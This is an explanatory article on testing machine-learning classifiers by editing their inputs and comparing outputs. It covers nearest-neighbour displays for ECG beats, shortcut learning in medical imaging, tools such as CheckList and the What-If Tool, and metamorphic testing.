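# Testing a classifier's reasoning by editing its inputs

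## What editing an input can reveal about a classifier

Input editing tests a machine-learning model by changing its input in a meaningful way, running the model again and comparing the outputs. For example, a cardiologist might stretch the trace of a heartbeat, or a radiologist might paint healthy tissue over part of a scan. Both know roughly how such a change should affect the diagnosis. If the model's output changes as they expect, its reasoning looks more credible. If the output changes in some other way, or doesn't change when it should, the discrepancy needs explaining. The simplest form of the method requires no access to the model's internal workings, and it depends more on knowledge of the subject, such as cardiology, than on knowledge of neural networks.

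### Scores, embeddings and neighbours

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a heart trace, to one of several classes. It usually gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Although the scores tend to add up to one and can look like probabilities, a classifier isn't guaranteed to be right nine times in ten when it outputs 0.9.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a small prototype built around Quick, Draw!, a collection of crowdsourced doodles whose classes include onions and blueberries. Given a drawing of an onion, a classifier of this kind might output 0.8 for onion, 0.1 for blueberry and smaller scores for the other classes (the numbers are invented). A neural network computes these scores through a series of layers, and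 each hidden layer turns the drawing into a list of numbers. The list from one chosen layer is the drawing's embedding. It works like a set of coordinates, so drawings with similar lists lie close together. The network develops these embeddings while learning to separate the classes, so closeness reflects the features the network relies on, which may have little to do with how many pixels two drawings share.

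An input's nearest neighbours are the training examples whose embeddings lie closest to its own, and a person can examine them alongside the classifier's score. If nearly all of a drawing's neighbours are onions that resemble it, similar training examples support the prediction, but if half are onions and half are blueberries, the drawing is near the boundary between the two classes, and the neighbours may show why. When Suresh and colleagues erased the inner rings of a drawn onion, its neighbours changed to almost all blueberries, which suggested to them that the model had learned to associate inner circles with onions. This result is not very worrying, because a drawn onion without its rings is more or less a circle, and a person might hesitate over it too.

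### The procedure

The onion test already contains the whole procedure, which has four steps:

1. State an expectation. Someone who knows the subject decides what the edit should do to the correct answer. This is the domain expectation.
2. Make the edit, either to the whole input or to a selected region.
3. Run the model again on the edited input, with nothing else changed.
4. Compare the new prediction, scores and neighbours with the old ones, and the difference with the expectation.

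The order matters because someone who has already seen the result can usually find a reason for it. The comparison should also include the score and the neighbours, as well as the predicted class. A score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the prediction, and the neighbours can change while the score barely moves.

Most of the practical difficulty is in the second step, making the edit. The edit has to change what the person means to change and little else. It also has to leave an input that resembles the training data, because the output for an off-distribution input (one unlike anything in training) may mean little. Erasing a ring from a doodle is easy, but changing one feature of a photograph is much harder, and Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) used an image-generating network to do it in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*. Their users follow much the same loop of forming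 a hypothesis about what a classifier responds to, encoding it as an edit and checking whether the output supports it.

### Two kinds of expectation

A classifier gives input x a score f(x) for some class, and T(x) is the edited input. An invariance expectation is that the edit leaves the prediction unchanged, so f(T(x)) stays close to f(x). A directional expectation is that the edit moves the prediction towards a named class, so f(T(x)) exceeds f(x) for that class.

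In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave both ideas a standard form for text in a testing method called CheckList. One of their tasks was sentiment analysis, in which a classifier judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about flying somewhere should not alter its sentiment, so this is an invariance test. When they tested Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019, it failed 20.8% of such place-name swaps. For a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that the predicted sentiment did not become more positive. They counted a failure only when it rose by more than 0.1, and the same model failed 34.6% of the time. This test is lenient because a model can pass without its prediction becoming more negative. A stricter directional test requires the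 prediction to move the expected way, as when a physician expects that stretching an abnormally narrow heartbeat will push the prediction towards "normal".

Whether an edit should change a classifier's output depends on the task. Swapping one place name for another should not change the sentiment of a text. But Ribeiro and colleagues also tested classifiers that decide whether two questions are duplicates, and for that task, changing a place name in only one of the questions should make the pair count as different.

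Neither kind of test needs a correct label for the original input, because each compares two of the classifier's outputs. The tester can therefore use any unlabelled tweet. But the two kinds catch different faults. For example, a classifier that returned the same answer for every input would pass every invariance test. *Beyond Accuracy* predates today's large language models, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to them.

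### Why high accuracy is not enough

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. A high score does not make further probing unnecessary, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, often by a random split, so any accidental regularity in one is present in the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) identifies this as the reason average accuracy overestimates how well such models will do on data from other sources. A shortcut is a cue of this sort, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it.

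In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The test images followed the same pattern, so all three rules would do well on them, and testing on more images like these could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. Moving a single star would have exposed the same thing, because that edit carries an invariance expectation, meaning the prediction should not change.

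In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested pneumonia classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). A classifier trained on two of the systems together scored 0.931 on new images from those two, but 0.815 on images from the third. The gap was probably due to a difference in prevalence between the training systems: 34.2% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from the other. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospital system was also detectable from the image, since a separate network identified the right training system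 for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

Zech and colleagues then tested the suspected cause by varying the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both training hospital systems had the same rate, the classifier did about as well on the third system as on the two it was trained on. When one training system had ten times the rate of the other, performance improved on the training systems but not on the third. This is fairly strong evidence that prevalence mattered, though they could not say which other differences between hospitals also contributed.

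Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn the shortcut of detecting the drain instead of the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this example as its test case. A classifier that relies on this shortcut may miss patients who don't have a drain yet, and they are the ones who most need the diagnosis.

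In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by blacking out either the lungs or everything else in chest X-rays, then testing classifiers trained on whole images. For all five conditions they studied, the classifiers did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. A radiology resident given images without the lungs found only 2 of 35 conditions. The masking itself may explain part of the difference between the classifiers' results on the two kinds of image, because lungs cut out along their outline make a strange image, and one of the conditions, an enlarged heart, is not in the lungs. Even so, classifiers that had learned to use the same signs as the resident should also have done poorly without the lungs.

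Larger and newer systems still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found a similar pattern in medical multiple-choice questions, where a panel of open models averaged 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it. Wang and colleagues also edited 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the wrong ones, evening out the options while keeping the picture and the right answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when it should have held steady, and the models chose the reworded wrong options more often and the untouched ones less often. Some of the fall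 may have occurred because the rewording made wrong options more plausible. The paper concludes only that the score cannot show when the models use the images, not that they never do.

### What a saliency map leaves open

A saliency map, the best-known alternative to editing, scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. The scores come from covering parts of the image or from gradients (the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes), and they usually appear as a coloured heat map over the picture. Such a map can expose a shortcut that occupies a separate part of the image. For example, a bright patch over a hospital's metal marker suggests that the classifier is relying on the marker.

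A heat map is much less useful when the good and bad reasons for a prediction lie in the same part of the image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user how the network uses it. Kirchler and colleagues tested a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. The heat maps concentrated on the mouth, as one would hope. But when Kirchler and colleagues edited the faces, closing an open mouth barely lowered the score in some of them. Darker skin and hair could turn an uncertain prediction into a confident "not smiling", and more make-up pushed the score towards "smiling". A heat map has no good way to show that colour matters. The example uses only a handful of chosen faces, so it shows what a heat map can miss but not how often. The researchers also concede that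 skin colour and lighting are hard to separate in such edits.

Sourget and colleagues found a harder case in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, particularly in the ratio between the disc and the paler cup inside it; the size of the disc alone is not a sign of disease. The saliency method highlighted the disc, and performance fell to near chance when they blacked it out. But when they enlarged the visible patch around the disc in only one class of images, the classifier trained on discs alone separated the two classes perfectly, even at the smallest enlargement. It was responding to size, so although the region was right, the feature was at least partly wrong.

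*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which saliency maps helped participants notice some of the features a network was sensitive to. The maps gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for a new image, which is what a person must do when considering an edit.

### Who chooses the edit

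A person chose what to change in all of these examples, but an algorithm can also search for the change. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong, 2017) describes a method that alters an image to find the part most responsible for a classifier's decision. Other algorithms look for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer. When the result is a picture, it is called a counterfactual image, which is a generated version of the original that the classifier assigns to another class. Which change is smallest depends on the chosen measure of closeness between two inputs, and Suresh and colleagues point out that how to measure closeness is an open question.

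A person choosing the edits tests only the features they think of, so they won't erase a hospital marker if it hasn't occurred to them. An automated search isn't limited in this way, but somebody still has to work out what it changed. Kirchler and colleagues show an automated edit along a learned "make-up" dimension that also altered the shape of the face and the facial hair, so the shift in score had several possible causes. They prefer to let the user inspect every edited image and reject the bad ones. Their own method also relies on judgement, because its results depend heavily on which reference faces the user picks to supply the new features.

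### Origins

The idea is older than machine learning. Modellers in engineering, economics and climate science have long practised sensitivity analysis, in which they vary a mathematical model's inputs and record how its output changes. The simplest form changes one input at a time, which makes the result easy to read but misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Software engineers developed the metamorphic test, which checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should when its inputs change, and Ribeiro and colleagues took their two kinds of expectation from it. By 2019 there were enough tools for neural networks that Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, could distinguish passive observation, where a person receives a fixed display such as a heat map,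 from interactive observation, where the person changes the input and tests hypotheses. In the same year, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) described an open-source program for trying a model in hypothetical situations with little coding. The program mainly served people who already knew machine learning. Suresh and colleagues instead designed their heartbeat editor for physicians, and showed them the nearest neighbours alongside each edit. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) names the What-If Tool as one of the two existing tools most similar to its own.

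## How an input editor works

Suresh and colleagues built a heartbeat editor with a classifier, a display of the training examples most similar to the heartbeat on screen, and a few tools for changing that heartbeat. Editors for other kinds of data work similarly. They differ mainly in how a person can change an input without ruining it, which is easy for a number in a table and hard for a photograph.

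### The classifier

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity as a line. In a normal beat, a small bump (the P wave) appears as the upper chambers activate. A tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex) follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a broader bump (the T wave) appears as they recover. An ectopic beat starts in the wrong part of the heart. Doctors call it ventricular if it starts in the ventricles and supraventricular if it starts above them. A fusion beat combines a normal beat with a ventricular ectopic one.

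The classifier sorts single heartbeats into these four classes. Suresh and colleagues took the beats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Dataset, a public collection labelled by physicians. Each beat is a list of measurements, 125 per second, padded to 1.5 seconds, so the network receives fewer than 200 numbers. They copied the network's design from an earlier paper, then trained the network on 81,123 beats and tested it on another 20,284.

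| Class | Accuracy on the test set | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 95.7% | 7.1% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Fusion | 70.4% | 0.8% |
| All classes together | 98.3% | |

The classifier's overall accuracy mostly reflects its performance on normal beats. A classifier that labeled every beat normal would score about 89%, and this one misclassifies roughly three in ten supraventricular and fusion beats. If the training set has the same proportions as the whole dataset, it contains only about 650 fusion beats. Developers often compensate for this kind of shortage by adding altered copies of the rare examples. Suresh and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted to see whether their display would reveal the shortage.

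### From a heartbeat to its neighbours

The network's last hidden layer turns each beat into 32 numbers, which are the beat's embedding. The software computes the embedding of every training beat. When a physician opens a new beat x, the software computes its embedding too, and then the Euclidean distance (ordinary straight-line distance, extended to 32 dimensions) between x and each training beat t:

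d(x, t) = √[(e₁(x) − e₁(t))² + (e₂(x) − e₂(t))² + … + (e₃₂(x) − e₃₂(t))²]

Here e₁(x) is the first of the 32 numbers for x, e₂(x) the second, and so on. The 50 training beats with the smallest distances are the nearest neighbours.

The software could apply the same formula to the raw traces, but it would then compare them point by point, so two beats of the same shape would be far apart if one began slightly later. If it uses the embedding instead, the neighbours are only as good as the features the network has learned, and a physician may be able to tell when those features are poor.

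The screen shows the beat on the left, a histogram of the neighbours' classes on the right, and a row of 50 dots between them. Each dot represents one neighbour and is coloured by class, and the dots are ordered from most to least similar. The physician can drag a selection box, or brush, along the row to see the traces of the selected neighbours overlaid above it. The brush starts on the five most similar beats. The overlaid traces look almost like a single line when they agree and noisy when they disagree, and a single trace that differs from the rest is easy to spot.

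The dots show the order of the neighbours but not their distances. In early versions, Suresh and colleagues spaced the dots by distance, but the distances would have meant little to a physician, and some dots were too close together to select easily. The drawback of the final design is that the row always has 50 dots, even when nothing in the training set is close to the beat. A user can then notice the problem only from the traces, which may look unlike the input or unlike each other.

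The histogram amounts to a simple formula. If n(c, x) is the number of neighbours of x that belong to class c, and k is the number of neighbours retrieved (50 here), the class share is

p(c, x) = n(c, x) / k

In one of the paper's examples, 30 of the 50 neighbours were supraventricular and 20 were normal, giving shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These shares depend on k, although they look like probabilities. Only 3 of the 15 most similar neighbours were normal, so with k = 15 the shares would have been 0.8 and 0.2. The order of the dots therefore provides information that the histogram leaves out.

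The traces also showed a possible cause of the split. The normal neighbours further along the row tended to have a more raised T wave than the supraventricular ones. A physician could check the input's T wave and decide which group the beat resembled more, or conclude that it was ambiguous and order more tests.

Other splits occur because the physicians who labelled the dataset could see the beats before and after each one, while the network receives only a single beat. Some beats in the dataset therefore look almost identical but have different labels. Editing a single beat cannot restore the missing context, but seeing two near-identical neighbours in different colours may prompt someone to ask how the beats were labelled.

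### The neighbours and the network can disagree

The majority class among a beat's neighbours is also a prediction, and it can differ from the class the network scores highest. The network's output layer computes the scores from the 32 numbers, using weights fitted to the whole training set, while the neighbour count depends on only 50 nearby beats. In an invented example, the network gives a beat a score of 0.55 for supraventricular, but the beat lies at the edge of a region crowded with normal beats, so 28 of its 50 neighbours are normal and the majority class is normal. Such cases are probably more common for the rare classes, since normal beats make up 89.3% of the data and can outnumber the others among a beat's neighbours.

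Suresh and colleagues used the network's highest-scoring class as the prediction in the comparison display, which had no neighbours, and the majority class in the neighbour displays. The 98.3% accuracy is for the network's prediction, and the majority class's accuracy may be higher or lower. An edit can change one prediction without changing the other, so anyone reporting that an edit "changed the prediction" should specify which one.

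### The four edits

The editor offers four transformations. Amplify makes the trace taller, dampen makes it flatter, stretch makes it wider and compress makes it narrower. A physician can combine them and apply them to the whole trace or to a brushed region, for example to widen the QRS complex without changing the rest of the beat. The physician has to find the QRS complex by eye. Suresh and colleagues mention automatic detection of such segments as an option they did not explore.

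Suresh and colleagues chose the four edits through discussion with a cardiologist. The editor is meant to compare the model's response with the user's expectation, and physicians have no expectation about most of the mathematical operations that software can apply to a list of measurements. Suresh and colleagues therefore wanted edits that suited the type of data, mattered for the task and matched the way users already thought. They consider inverting a photograph's colours a bad edit because the result would not occur naturally, and changing single pixels a bad edit because people look at pictures at a much higher level. Physicians do already think about the height and width of the waves in a heartbeat.

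The choice of tools also limits what a physician can test. For example, the absence of a P wave is one sign of a supraventricular beat. Dampening can flatten a P wave almost to nothing, but none of the four edits can add one to a beat that lacks it. A physician can therefore test how the classifier responds when a P wave is nearly removed, but not when one is added.

### Comparing the rows

After each edit, the software runs the edited beat through the network and adds a row below the old one, with its own trace, dots and histogram. Lines link the neighbours that appear in both rows. Many lines mean the beat has kept most of its neighbours, and the physician can follow a line to see whether that neighbour has become more or less similar.

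The density of the lines corresponds to another simple formula. If N(x) is the set of neighbours before the edit and N(T(x)) the set after it, the overlap is

O = |N(x) ∩ N(T(x))| / k

The top of the fraction counts the neighbours that appear in both sets. An overlap of 1 means that every neighbour stayed, and an overlap of 0 means that none did.

The following table starts from the paper's beat with 30 supraventricular and 20 normal neighbours. Everything after the first row is invented.

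| | Supraventricular | Normal | Kept from the original 50 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beat | 30 (0.60) | 20 (0.40) | | |
| After stretching | 12 (0.24) | 38 (0.76) | 28 | 0.56 |
| After dampening | 30 (0.60) | 20 (0.40) | 10 | 0.20 |

Stretching replaces 22 of the neighbours, mostly with normal ones, and the majority class changes from supraventricular to normal. A class's share can change only when neighbours are replaced, so it can't change by more than 1 − O, where O is the overlap between the old and new sets of neighbours. A very high overlap therefore guarantees a stable histogram. Here the limit is 0.44 and the actual change is 0.36.

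The histogram can stay the same even when the edit replaces most of the neighbours. In the dampening row, 40 of the 50 neighbours are new, but the histogram is unchanged because the edit moved the beat to another part of the embedding space that happens to have the same mix of classes. Someone who looked only at the histogram would wrongly conclude that the network ignores height.

A low overlap between the old and new neighbours can be harmless. The training set probably contains more than 70,000 normal beats, and many must look alike. In a crowded region, a tiny movement can therefore replace most of the 50 nearest beats with practically identical ones. Comparing the traces of the old and new neighbours shows whether this has happened.

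### Stretching a heartbeat and erasing an onion's rings

The paper's demonstration begins with a narrow beat that the model classifies as supraventricular. Suresh and colleagues treat narrowness as one indicator of that class. A physician might guess that the model is responding to the width. If so, stretching the beat should move the prediction towards normal. When Suresh and colleagues stretched it, the new row did contain more normal neighbours.

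This is a directional test on a single beat. Stretching the whole trace widens every wave and the gaps between them, so the result does not show which width mattered. A physician could then brush the QRS complex and stretch only that.

A physician can also use the editor without a specific guess to test, by making several small changes that shouldn't matter and checking whether the neighbours stay roughly the same. If a slight change switches most of them from supraventricular to normal, the original prediction was fragile, whatever the cause.

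The onion test, in which erasing the rings changed the neighbours to blueberries, uses the same design with a different display and tools. The neighbours appear side by side, because overlaid drawings would be unreadable, and the tools draw, erase or add shapes. No expert had to choose the tools, since anyone who can recognise an onion can predict how erasing the rings should affect the result. Suresh and colleagues also sketched versions for tweets, where the edits might replace words with synonyms or rephrase the text, and for photographs, where a user might paint in a group of trees. These were mock-ups, and only the heartbeat editor went through a user study.

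### Editing a row in a table

Gehrmann and colleagues call this a forward interaction because the person changes the input and the model then runs as usual. Forward interaction is simplest when the input is a row in a table, since each column already has a meaning, such as age or income, and changing one cell leaves the others unchanged.

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presented a tool of this kind called Prospector. It lets data scientists inspect single cases and view partial dependence, which is how the prediction varies with one feature. Wexler and colleagues describe Prospector as close to their own What-If Tool, in which a user selects a person from a dataset, changes the value in one field and runs the model again. But they argue that Prospector relies on the features being independent, which is often false. For example, age and years of work experience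 usually rise together, so changing only one can describe somebody who could not exist.

The main example uses American census data and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with capital gains of $3,411, the network gave that outcome a score of 0.336. Raising the capital gains to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991. This suggests that the network associates higher capital gains with higher income.

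The tool can also search the dataset for the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. That person had no capital gains, but was also slightly younger and worked longer hours, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of capital gains. The partial dependence plot did, because it shows how the score for the same person changes as one feature varies. Small capital gains pushed the network's score towards low income and large ones pushed it towards high income, while zero, the value for about 90% of people in the data, did not push it towards low income. The single edit that raised capital gains had therefore given a correct result that was easy to overgeneralise.

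By default, the plot uses ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Capital gains run from 0 to about 100,000, so the points would be roughly 11,000 apart and could easily miss what happens around 3,411. Users can set a narrower range.

The What-If Tool finds a similar person by comparing the original features, whereas the heartbeat editor finds neighbours by comparing embeddings. For a numerical feature, the tool divides the difference between two people by the feature's standard deviation, so that a gap of 1,000 dollars doesn't outweigh a gap of ten years just because the number is larger. For a category such as occupation, the distance is zero if the two people match, and otherwise it is the probability that two people drawn from the dataset would match. The tool then adds up the distances, or combines them as a Euclidean distance if the user prefers. This method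 doesn't need access to the model's hidden layers, but the similarity it measures doesn't reflect anything the model has learned.

### Removing part of a picture

A photograph is stored as pixels, not labeled objects, so to remove a boat mast, a person has to select its pixels and the software has to replace them.

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes an editor in which the user paints over part of an image and the software fills it by inpainting, which continues the surrounding picture into the gap. The classifier runs in the web browser, so new scores appear almost at once. For a photograph of moored boats, the classifier's top class was correctly "dock", but it changed to "ocean liner" when the user replaced a few masts with sky. In another example, the user removed the ball, glove and base from a picture of a baseball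 player and filled the gaps with brown dirt. The classifier still recognised a baseball player, although its scores changed. These are chosen examples, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how often each occurs.

Cabrera and colleagues compare their method with automatic ones that place grey squares at random over an image or divide it into patches of similar pixels. With either automatic method, the hidden part may not be something a person would name. Users who select the region themselves can choose a mast or a glove, and they are more likely to have an expectation about it.

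The tool in *Interaction as Explanation* (2024) masks the selected parts of an image instead of filling them with realistic content. When the user masked the background of a photograph of a golden retriever, the label stayed the same, but its score fell to 0.49. After a second mask, the label changed to "labrador retriever" with a score of 0.83. Masking is simpler than inpainting, but a masked image is more likely to differ from the classifier's training data.

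A saliency map can also be used to choose the region to edit. *A User Interface for Explaining Machine Learning Model Explanations* (Kadir, Selim and colleagues, 2023) describes EMILE-UI, a tool that does this. The user moves a slider to set what percentage of the image to remove. The software removes that amount from the most relevant parts in one copy and from the least relevant parts in another, then shows how the prediction changes. If the map is accurate, removing the parts it marks as most relevant should damage the prediction sooner than removing the least relevant ones. In the paper's example, the prediction for a picture of a car changed to "cat" after the software removed features around the number plate. The tool is mainly for testing the map, but this result also raises a question about the classifier, because removing a number plate doesn't make a car look like a cat.

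### Moving part of one heart into another

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor for heart scans that replaces a part of the heart with the same part from another patient. Removing a part of a medical scan would rarely make sense, because no patient lacks a left ventricle, for example.

They demonstrated it on a classifier that predicts high blood pressure from magnetic resonance scans, each a video of 50 frames. They had 23,043 patients' scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and used 18,434 of them for training. A separate program had already outlined three segments in every scan: the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscular wall around it and the cavity of the right ventricle. The replacement method, MorphMix, then works as follows:

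1. The user picks a target scan, such as one that the classifier labels as showing high blood pressure.
2. The user picks source scans with the opposite prediction. Filters can restrict them to patients of a similar age, for example, so that age does not cause the difference.
3. The user chooses which segments to replace.
4. The software deletes those segments from the target and lines up the centre of each source segment with the centre of the gap.
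5. Starting from the centre, it copies pixels outwards from the source into the target. For a video, it can do this frame by frame.
6. The classifier runs on the recombined scan.

Everything outside the replaced segments stays identical, so any change in the prediction must come from the replacement. The cause may be a flaw in the replacement, such as a visible seam or a gap where the two shapes don't fit.

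Three segments allow seven combinations: each one alone, each pair, and all three together. Guo and colleagues took 100 scans. The classifier had predicted high blood pressure for 21 of them and not for the other 79. They swapped each combination between every pair of scans from the two groups, in both directions, which produced 21 × 79 × 2 × 7 = 23,226 recombined scans. As they expected, replacing more segments changed more predictions. But replacing only the wall of the left ventricle changed none, even though doctors look for a thickened wall when they assess high blood pressure.

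A cardiologist who reviewed the scans suggested that the edit was at fault. The wall surrounds the cavity, so in a real heart neither can change shape without the other, and a thick wall pasted around an unchanged cavity does not depict a heart with a thick wall. This is plausible, but the classifier might also have failed to learn the sign. Its AUC was only 0.65, fairly close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so there is no strong reason to assume it used the wall properly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Changing the wall and cavity together would produce a more realistic heart but make it harder to attribute the result to the wall.

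### Rewriting a sentence

Text is easier to edit than a picture because anyone can delete a word and still have a readable sentence. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google program in which the user edits a text, runs the model on it and compares the two versions side by side.

One example is a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. It was correct on all 56 test sentences that contained the word "not", which suggested that it could handle negation. Edits to the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" tested this further. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" but changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. Both results match what an English speaker would expect. The second edit is the more demanding test, because a classifier that simply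 treated "not" and "worst" as bad words would have failed it.

The tool can also produce edits automatically. It can swap words for their opposites, translate a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, or search for small changes that cause the classifier to make an error. It records which text each new version came from.

Like the heartbeat editor, it can retrieve nearest neighbours from the training data. Tenney and colleagues used this feature on a model that summarises news articles. The model had wrongly written that a cricketer was replaced as captain "by former captain". Among the 25 training examples most similar to the faulty case, the word "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times. They took this as a sign that the training data had made the phrase likely. The counts are reasonable evidence for this hypothesis, but the researchers did not change those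 examples and retrain the model to confirm it.

### Editing by written instruction

All of these tools offer a fixed set of operations or require the user to make each change by hand. Since 2025, several research groups have worked on a more flexible approach, in which a person describes the change in words and a generative model makes it. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) catalogues 51 interactive systems for generating images. Their controls include text instructions, sliders, brushes, sketches and dragging. These systems are for controlling what an image generator produces, so to test a classifier with one, the user also has to run the classifier on the image before and after the edit.

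*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes software in which an AI agent looks for features a classifier relies on. The agent writes a list of instructions for an image-editing model, which changes one aspect of a picture at a time. The software then compares the classifier's scores. A person could presumably write the instructions instead, since they are in ordinary language.

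For signals such as heartbeats, the closest counterpart is InstructTime, the method in *Instruction-based Time Series Editing* (2025). It converts the signal and the instruction into embeddings in a shared space, mixes them and turns the mixture back into a signal. More weight on the instruction gives a stronger edit. This control is important because an instruction such as "slightly wider" doesn't specify an amount, whereas a stretch tool can widen a beat by an exact percentage. The paper lists healthcare as future work, so it does not show that the method produces believable heartbeats.

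Medical images have received more attention. In *PRISM* (2025), a user changes the text that describes a scan, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, retrained on medical images, produces a matching scan. The software then checks whether the image changed in the direction the words did:

S = (ΔX · ΔT) / (‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖)

ΔX is the difference between the embeddings of the new and old images, and ΔT is the difference between the embeddings of the new and old texts. The score S is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software discards any image that scores below 0.1, a lenient threshold that allows directions up to about 84 degrees apart. The check has no separate term for unwanted changes, so an image could pass even if the edit altered something the text did not mention.

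Other methods restrict the edit to one area to prevent such changes. InstructX2X, from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), makes local edits to medical images from written instructions. Its developers found few datasets with reliable descriptions of edits, so they built one from medical questions and answers that experts had already checked. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) groups existing methods by how they alter the source image. Those that combine text with a mask leave everything outside the masked region unchanged by design. Another group adjusts the generator's response to individual words, but this works best when the old and new descriptions differ by only a few words. Clinical reports are free text, and disease names often take several words.

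With written instructions, a physician could ask for a P wave where there was none, which the heartbeat editor cannot add. But stretching a trace has a predictable result, whereas a generative model's output depends on how it interprets the request and on its training data. These methods mostly provide only the editing step, so a physician who wanted to type "add a P wave" and see how a classifier's nearest neighbours change would probably still need someone to assemble the tool.

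## What a shifted prediction does and does not show

When a physician stretches a heartbeat and the prediction moves towards normal, the result shows only that stretching that beat in that way changed that model's output. The claim that the model uses the width of the beat is much broader and depends on several further assumptions, each of which could be false.

### The causal effect of an edit

For a model f, an input x and an edit T, the change in the output is

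Δ = f(T(x)) − f(x)

where f gives the score for one class. If the supraventricular score is 0.80 before stretching and 0.30 after it, Δ is −0.50 (the numbers are invented). This difference is a true causal effect. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, so they compare groups of patients and estimate an average. A tester can run both versions of an input through a classifier with every weight unchanged, so only the edit can have caused the difference. The exception is a model whose output varies between runs on the same input. The tester then has to run each version several times and compare the averages.

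The edit changes the model's output, not the patient's heart. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a bank's lending model that rejects an applicant but would have accepted her if she had earned 5,000 euros more and had one loan fewer. That is true of the model, but it may be poor advice, because by the time she has earned the rise and repaid the loan, she may be five years older, and the model may reject her because of her age.

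Getting from Δ to "the model uses feature A" takes four more claims:

1. The edit changed A and nothing else that the model responds to.
2. The edited input is ordinary enough for the model to treat it as it treats real inputs.
3. The edit has a similar effect on other inputs.
4. No competing explanation predicts the same shift about as well.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had a similar problem long before neural networks were common. They often cannot tell whether a program's output is right because they lack a test oracle, a practical way to determine the correct answer. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the metamorphic test, which instead compares the program's outputs on two related inputs.

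One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from x to y must be as long as the shortest route from y to x. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two lengths differ, at least one is wrong, even though the tester doesn't know the correct length.

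Chen and colleagues were interested in tests that a program had already passed. In another example, a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, it correctly returns position 6. Chen and colleagues used this correct answer to construct two more tests, searching for the numbers on either side of 25. The program fails to find 18 or 40 because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Editing a correctly classified heartbeat is useful for the same reason, since a correct prediction may also come from a faulty rule.

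A metamorphic test checks a relation between f(x) and f(T(x)). Invariance and directional expectations are both such relations. The tester needs to know only how the correct answer should change, but working that out requires knowledge of the subject. Even the route example requires some, because the test is invalid if the network has one-way roads.

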